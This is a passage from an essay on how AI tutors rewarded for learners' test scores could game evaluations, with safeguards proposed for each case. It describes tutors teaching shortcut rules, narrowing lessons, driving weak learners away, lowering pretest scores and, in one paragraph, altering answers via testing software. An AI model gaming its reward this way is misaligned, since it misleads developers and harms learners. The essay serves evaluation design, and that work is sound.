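Tutor A could also teach its learners that most alarms are false. They could remember this rule for years and apply it without any calculation. It gives the right answer for the medical test, where a positive result means a 15% chance of illness, and for the football camera, where an alarm means a 4.5% chance that the man is banned. The rule will probably work on next year's questions too, because problems about rare events have surprising answers and question writers like them.

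Now suppose a patient has symptoms, and half of the people with those symptoms have the disease. If she tests positive, the chance that she is ill is about 95%, but a learner who follows the rule will tell her that she is probably healthy.

For this test, the rule holds as long as fewer than 1 person in 19 is ill. At exactly 1 in 19, 100 out of 1,900 people are ill, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 1,800 healthy people, 5% test positive, which is also 90. If the disease is more common, most positive results are correct.

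Teachers have passed on rules like this for generations. The rule "altogether means add" works for many word problems in a first arithmetic book, but it fails on this one: "Ann and Tom have 12 apples altogether. Tom has 5. How many does Ann have?"

AI models have also shown this mix of correct answers and basic errors. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. But when they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that required them to produce an example of it. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may do better on these tasks, but the problem hasn't gone away. In *Benchleaking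 Is Accelerating* (2026), Lo and Lo found that strong scores on familiar benchmark tasks drop sharply when the requirements or the starting code change slightly.

These are failures in what models learned for themselves. No one knows whether an AI tutor would pass on rules like "most alarms are false", but a reward for right answers would encourage it to.

A "what if" question is a good defence. For example, Tutor A's rule fails if a question asks what would happen if half of the people tested had the disease. To find such questions, test writers could ask someone to write half a page of tips for a person who has never studied the subject. If people can pass with only the tips, the test needs questions on which the tips fail.

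The weakness is that the test writers have to anticipate the rule a tutor might teach. After they add a question about a common disease, Tutor A can teach "most alarms are false unless the thing is common" and recover its lead. Asking for explanations helps only if learners can't predict the question, since they can memorise a sentence about the large number of healthy people as easily as a rule.

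### Narrowing

All the shortcuts so far produce right answers without understanding. A tutor can also teach the tested material well and drop everything else. For example, every question in the medical-test family supplies the base rate, but in real life people have to find it and decide whether a figure for the whole population applies to someone with symptoms. Tutor B could raise its scores by cutting those skills from the lesson and spending the time on more worked examples.

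An article in Education Week (2008) describes a school leader who saw nothing wrong with teaching to the test, because her state's test measured important things. But time spent on tested material is taken from untested material, and the harm depends on how important that material is. The pattern in the three states' test results is reasonable evidence that teachers narrow what they teach in this way. There is also some evidence from AI training, where EDUARDO stopped setting independent work altogether because the benefits would have come after the test.

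The losses might extend beyond topics. Tutor B could spend five minutes asking learners how sure they are of each answer, letting them follow a question of their own, or giving them a wrong explanation to catch. If these activities don't raise the score, training will tend to remove them. Learners might then become overconfident, less curious or too willing to believe an AI. This is conjecture, though the reasoning is the same as for the loss of independent work.

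A wider test reduces the problem. According to another Education Week article (2008), the US National Assessment of Educational Progress uses matrix sampling to cover far more of a subject than a typical state test does. Developers can also test some of the other qualities directly. To measure calibration, they could ask learners to give the probability that each of their answers is right, then average (probability − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

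Suppose three groups of learners each get 70% of the questions right:

| Stated confidence | Score |
|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.27 |
| 70% every time | 0.21 |
| 95% on the half they know well, 45% on the rest, and right that often | 0.15 |

A tutor could get learners from the first row to the second by teaching them to report 70% confidence in every answer. They would be well calibrated on average but wouldn't know which answers to check. Reaching the third row requires self-knowledge, so the measure is worth having, but much of the early improvement may not reflect any.

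Tests of doubt have a similar weakness. If a test rewards learners for catching an AI's errors, a tutor can teach them to object to everything, so the test must also include plenty of correct AI answers. Curiosity is even harder to measure, because once learners know that asking questions earns marks, their questions are no longer much evidence of curiosity. Wang and Huang describe a "whack-a-mole" pattern in AI training, in which each fix tends to lead to gaming of a quality nobody was monitoring.

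### False beliefs that no question covers

A tutor that narrows what it teaches leaves learners ignorant of what it omits. It can also leave them with a false belief, which may be worse because they have no reason to check it.

Suppose Tutor B tells its learners that if one positive result isn't convincing, the patient should take the test again, and two positives make illness likely. This is right if the two tests' errors are independent, and the chance of illness after two positives is then about 77%. But false alarms can have a lasting cause, such as a harmless condition that also sets off the test. The healthy people who tested positive the first time will then do so again, and the chance of illness stays at about 15%. If the errors are independent in every question about repeated tests, B's learners can get full marks and still be wrong about many real patients.

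Explaining the exception takes several minutes, adds nothing to the score, and might confuse learners on the scored questions. A tutor trained on the score would therefore tend to leave it out, so B could omit it without having any tendency to mislead.

Practice tests can teach false beliefs by accident, though no study has shown an AI tutor doing this. In *The positive and negative consequences of multiple-choice testing*, Roediger and Marsh found that taking a multiple-choice test helped people recall facts later. But the more wrong options people had read, the less the test helped and the more often they later gave wrong options as answers, even when warned not to guess. A tutor that drills multiple-choice questions could plant such errors without being penalized if the final test doesn't cover those facts.

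A developer can have experts check lessons for false statements, but this would miss false beliefs that learners form on their own and the tutor never corrects. Long, open-ended interviews with learners are better at finding these. If one learner in ten holds a particular false belief, interviewing 30 learners gives a 96% chance of including at least one who holds it. But the interviewer has to steer the conversation to the right topic and recognise the mistake. Interviews also take a lot of an expert's time, so a developer could use them for occasional checks but hardly for training.

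### Why more questions of the same kind don't help

When a test seems easy to game, a natural response is to make it longer. This reduces noise, but gaming isn't noise.

Suppose a coached learner can solve 80% of the problems that the usual authors would write, and 45% of other problems that need the same idea. The standard error of her score is about 9 points with 20 of the usual authors' questions, and about 1 point with 2,000. The longer test would make the developer more confident in the 80% figure, which is 35 points too high for the other problems.

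Keeping some questions secret doesn't fix this if they come from the same source as the training questions. In the MuSR experiment, the model improved about as much on the half it hadn't trained on, so a developer who checked only that half would have concluded that the model had learned to reason. Mancoridis and colleagues point out more generally that a score of 95% on a random sample of exam questions predicts 95% on other questions from that exam, but doesn't by itself predict success at anything else.

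A developer would learn more about Tutor A's learners from one question about a patient with symptoms than from another hundred about rare diseases. The developer should therefore spend most of the budget on new kinds of question and report the results for each kind separately. If a test had 15 questions of the usual kind and 5 of a new kind, the learner above would average about 71%. That score looks only slightly disappointing and hides a large failure on the new questions.

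### When coaching becomes understanding

If test writers keep adding new kinds of questions and the AI tutor keeps preparing learners for them, at some point teaching to the test is no longer objectionable.

Tutor A might replace "most alarms are false" with "most alarms are false if fewer than 1 person in 19 is ill". This fails when the hospital buys a better test with a false-alarm rate of 1%, because the limit is then 1 in 91. So A teaches learners to work out the limit from the error rates, which takes them most of the way to Bayes's theorem. The authors then ask about helmets, lasting causes of false alarms and where a base rate came from, and A prepares learners for those too. Eventually they can explain what an answer depends on, say how it would change, and solve problems that nobody has shown them. By the working definition, they understand the subject, even though the tutor was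 trained only to raise a score. (Philosophers who think it matters how a person came by their grasp might disagree.)

Coaching for many kinds of question may end up teaching the idea that connects them. Learners can remember tricks for three kinds of question, but probably not for three hundred. As the variety grows, teaching the connecting idea becomes easier than teaching a separate trick for each kind. This argument is weaker for narrow topics, where a short list of tricks may always be enough.

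Nobody can give every possible test, though, so a tester has to judge from a sample. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that this usually works for people because they generally misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a "keystone" if nobody with one of the usual misunderstandings could answer all of them correctly. Passing a keystone set is therefore good evidence that a person understands the concept, but not that a language model does, because a model may misunderstand it in ways that no person would.

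The same worry could apply to people taught by an AI. Test authors know the usual misunderstandings from experience with learners whose teachers weren't optimising against those particular questions. A tutor trained to raise the score could produce unusual misunderstandings, and training would favour the ones the questions miss. The same questions would then no longer be a keystone. This extends the theory beyond what Mancoridis and colleagues tested, and it may overstate the danger, because people bring their own memories and experience to a lesson, which probably limits how strange their misunderstandings can become.

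Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of understanding when the tutor has trained on similar tests. The best remaining evidence comes from kinds of problem the tutor never trained on. Suppose a tutor has trained on questions from five authors, and its learners score 80% on them. If they also score about 80% on equally hard questions from a sixth author who writes quite differently, they have learned something that carries over to new questions, whether or not the lessons count as coaching. A score of 45% would mean that much of what they learned was how to answer the other five authors' questions.

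## How scores could be raised without teaching anything

A sixth author's questions are good evidence the first time a developer uses them. If the developer revises the tutor and tries the same questions again, the score starts to shape the tutor, even if no lesson includes the questions. Scores can also rise because of who takes the test, how hard they try, or what help they have. Schools have knowingly exploited some of these weaknesses, and training could lead a tutor to exploit them without anyone intending it.

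### Secret questions wear out

Suppose a training team can't see 60 secret questions but finds out how well each version's learners do on them. The team tries a new opening example and keeps it if the score rises. Some changes that raise the score help learners across the subject, while others only happen to suit a few of the 60 questions. The team can't tell them apart, so it keeps both kinds, and after several hundred changes part of the improvement applies only to those 60 questions.

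Machine-learning researchers call the secret set a holdout set, and they call this problem overfitting to the holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) with a simulation. They gave each of 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases a random label and 10,000 random attributes, so there was nothing to learn. A simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them. The combination appeared to be right more than 63% of the time, although no method could beat 50% on new cases. It did equally well on both sets, so comparing the two scores would not have exposed the overfitting.

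Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For a tutor, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer submits a new version's average score on the open questions, which training uses.
2. The program compares it with the average on the secret questions.
3. If the two are close (within about 4 points, in the simulation), the program returns the open score. The developer learns only that they are close.
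4. If they are further apart, the program returns the secret score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of warnings.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering and the developer needs new questions.

A developer can check a great many versions this way, as long as few of them overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad results the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout set's size. For a test that people take, the guarantee is out of reach anyway. By the formula that Dwork and colleagues prove, estimates within 10 points for 50 versions, with 95% confidence and a budget of one warning, would take about 1.3 million secret questions. (They don't intend the formula for direct use, and looser settings worked in their simulation, but that still had 10,000 cases in the holdout set.)

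They also give a simpler argument that suits small tests better. After k yes-or-no answers about the secret questions, a developer has seen one of at most 2^k possible sequences of answers. The chance of a misleading result for the next version is therefore at most 2^k times the chance with fresh questions. Suppose there are 60 questions and, as before, a tutor's lead has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions. If the average lead follows a bell curve, fresh questions have about a 1 in 19,000 chance of overstating it by 5 points or more.

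| Yes-or-no answers so far | Highest possible chance of overstating the lead by 5 points or more |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 14 | 88% |

The actual risk is probably much lower than these limits. Still, a cautious developer could check only whether each new version beat the old one by a margin fixed in advance, and retire all 60 questions after ten of these yes-or-no answers. A score reported as a whole-number percentage can reveal nearly as much as seven such answers, so two of these reports would exceed the ten-answer limit. The developer can use the retired questions in lessons.

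Learners can also leak test questions, since they may go home and ask the tutor about one, such as the helmet problem. The developer can search the tutor's logs for test questions and retire any that turn up.

### Losing the weakest learners

Suppose a tutor teaches ten people who would score 20, 30, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 85 and 90 on a test a month later, an average of 60. If the two weakest don't come back for the test, the other eight average almost 69.

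A tutor could keep weak learners from returning for a delayed test without mentioning the test. It might give them problems they can't do until they quit, or tell them they have mastered the topic and needn't return. If the reward is the average score of those who return, training will favour whatever keeps weak learners away. It is conjecture that an AI tutor would learn to do this, but there is good evidence that schools have done so.

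The economist David Figlio found that Florida schools were more likely to suspend low scorers at test time, and suspended them for longer, according to the University of Florida's *Schools suspend poor students to raise test scores, study shows* (2006). Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) reports that his data covered 504 schools and 41,803 incidents that each led to the suspension of two pupils. Schools punished the weaker pupil more harshly all year, but the gap grew substantially during the testing period, which is hard to explain by behaviour alone.

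Texas schools could exempt some pupils from counting towards their ratings. The state required each group, such as Black or Hispanic pupils, to reach the pass rate separately, so the weakest group could hold down a school's rating. The rule was supposed to make schools help every group, but it also gave them a reason to exempt pupils in the weakest one. Cullen and Reback (2006) estimate in *Tinkering Toward Accolades* that schools inflated exemption rates by up to 14% for Black pupils and 7% for Hispanic pupils in years when those groups were behind others at the same school. A developer who requires a tutor to work for weak learners as a separate group could create the same incentive to exempt some of them.

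Exemptions can't explain most of Texas's rising scores, though. Inflating exemptions by 14% would raise an exemption rate of 20%, for example, to about 23%. Even if all the extra exempt pupils would have failed, exempting them would raise a pass rate of 41% only to about 42.5%. Black pupils' pass rate in mathematics actually rose from 41% to 73% in four years.

*Accountability Texas-style* (Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond, 2008) describes a more drastic form of exclusion in high schools, where tenth-grade scores rose as more ninth-graders repeated the year or disappeared from school. This is an association, and Cullen and Reback cite research showing that the rise in minority pupils repeating years began before the rating system.

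The main safeguard is to count everyone originally assigned to the tutor, including those who never took the test. In the example, the two missing learners could have scored anything from 0 to 100, so the average for all ten must be between 55 and 75, which is too wide a range to be useful. If only 3% of learners are missing, as in the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the range shrinks to 3 points. Trattner also recommends reporting whether baseline scores predict who returns. Equal dropout rates don't ensure a fair comparison, since one tutor may lose its weakest learners and the other its busiest.

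A training program needs to assign a score to each missing learner. A score of zero would stop a tutor from benefiting when weak learners leave, but the Kenyan prizes showed that a very low score also creates a large reward for attendance alone. The learner's baseline score would be a reasonable compromise. It would also help if somebody other than the tutor invited learners back and paid them for coming.

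### Lowering the starting point

A Florida official told Education Week that keeping low scorers away would no longer help schools, because since 2002 the state had rewarded improvement instead of overall performance. Under such a rule, a weak pupil can help a school because they have more room to improve. But a tutor can also gain by lowering the first score.

EDUARDO's reward was the share of the possible improvement that the learner achieved, so a learner who goes from 50% to 60% would produce a reward of 0.2. If she scores only 25% on the pre-test because she isn't trying, the same final score would produce 0.47. A tutor that introduces the pre-test to real people could call it a bit of fun that doesn't count, or begin with a confusing warm-up. Training would reinforce either tactic if it lowered the pre-test score.

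The safeguard is to measure the baseline before any contact with the AI. In Trattner's protocol, this also happens before random assignment, so learners can't adjust their effort to the group they are in.

If a course tests learners before and after every unit, adding up their gains can count the same learning twice. Suppose a learner takes equally hard tests of the whole subject and rises from 40% to 60% in the first unit. She then forgets a lot, starts the second unit at 45% and finishes at 65%. Her gains add up to 40 points, although she is only 25 points better than when she started. The other 15 points come from reteaching what she forgot, so rewarding the tutor for total gains favours lessons that fade quickly. One baseline test before the course and one delayed test after it would remove that incentive.

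### Effort on the day

Gneezy, List and colleagues showed in *Measuring Success in Education* (2019) that scores can rise substantially when people try harder during the test. Their 2017 working paper reports on 447 American and 280 Shanghai pupils who took a 25-question mathematics test. Just before it began, the researchers gave a random group of the Americans $25 each and said they would take back a dollar for every wrong or blank answer. The Shanghai pupils got a similar offer in yuan. Nobody knew about the money in advance, so it couldn't have affected how much they studied.

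The money raised American pupils' scores by about 1.4 to 1.6 questions, an effect size of 0.20 to 0.23. The pupils attempted more questions, especially near the end, and were more likely to get those questions right. The money made no difference in Shanghai, probably because pupils there were already trying hard. The study included only two American schools, so the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

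If a tutor raised test-day effort half as much as the money did, it would match the median effect of 0.10 in Kraft's review without teaching anything. The tutor might end each lesson by stressing how much the test matters, or tell learners it will be proud of a good score. A tutor could also reduce effort, since participants in the experiments by Liu and colleagues skipped more questions after using AI.

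A test can therefore measure persistence as well as knowledge. Persistence is valuable if learners also show it outside tests, but a pep talk about one test probably won't make them more persistent elsewhere.

The simplest safeguard is to pay everyone for correct answers, whichever tutor they had. Paying the 3,140 people needed to detect an effect of 0.1 up to $25 each would cost at most $78,500. Recording skipped questions and very fast answers is cheaper but harder to interpret. As Gneezy and colleagues note, a pupil may guess quickly because she can't solve the problem, not because she isn't trying. A developer could instead pay a random half of each tutor's learners. If a tutor's lead were 6 points without payment and 1 point with it, most of the lead would probably come from effort, though measuring such a difference well takes a large trial.

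### Hidden help

Someone who takes a test at home can look at her notes or ask another chatbot. An AI tutor could make this more likely by having her save a one-page summary of every lesson. Summaries are a normal study aid, so they wouldn't look suspicious in the logs, but training might favour them because learners raise their scores by consulting them during the test.

Other people can cheat on a learner's behalf. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year. They used a statistical technique to identify answer sheets that staff had probably altered, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, which puts the rate at 3 to 5%. Cheating also seemed to respond strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, so a low rate in a pilot study may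 not last once money depends on the scores.

Even rare cheating matters when the effects of teaching are small. If altered answers raise scores by 20 points in 5% of classes, the overall average rises by 1 point. If the standard deviation is 20 points, that is an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, half that of the median programme.

An AI tutor with access to the testing software could in principle alter answers. This would fit Wang and Huang's conjecture that capable systems move from gaming an evaluation to degrading it. Keeping the tutor's software separate from the testing software is an easy precaution.

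Supervision is the best defence against the other kinds of help. Testing 3,140 people in groups of 25 takes 126 sittings. If each needs one supervisor for two hours at $30 an hour, supervision costs about $7,600, plus the cost of rooms. That is small compared with the $157,000 in attendance payments. Dropout may be a bigger problem, because people who learned at home would have to travel to the test and some wouldn't come.

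Supervising a random sample of learners is a compromise between supervising everyone and supervising no one. Suppose Tutor A's learners average 70% at home and Tutor B's average 62%, but the supervised samples from both groups average 60%. A's lead at home then probably came from hidden help. Jacob and Levitt's work in Chicago similarly included a closely monitored retest. Discarding the scores of suspected cheats could bias the comparison, just as excluding people who don't seem to have tried can.

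### Who writes and chooses the test

A developer can create a false lead by writing a test that favours its own tutor, or by reporting only the most favourable of several tests that other people wrote. Suppose two tutors are equally good, and five short tests each estimate the difference between them with a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the most favourable of the five results will show a lead of about 6 points on average. That lead is due entirely to chance, even though independent authors wrote every question.

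The developer can also influence a test through the topic description given to the test's writers. If the description leaves out repeated medical tests, the questions probably will too, and no one will find out that the tutor teaches them badly. If the same AI model teaches the lessons and writes the test, the examples it tends to use may also turn up in both, even if no one passes them on.

It is therefore not enough for the questions to be written independently. A school or an outside body could commission the authors and settle the topic description before training starts. Once the developer has submitted the final version of its tutor, someone other than the developer could draw the questions at random. The outside body should also decide which authors to rehire, since authors who depend on the developer for work have a reason to write tests that suit its tutor.

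Test authors may also use the tutor. A teacher who plans her lessons with it could put its examples in the test without realising where they came from. Asking authors which AI tools they use would help, as would including some who have never used the tutor, though they may become hard to find.
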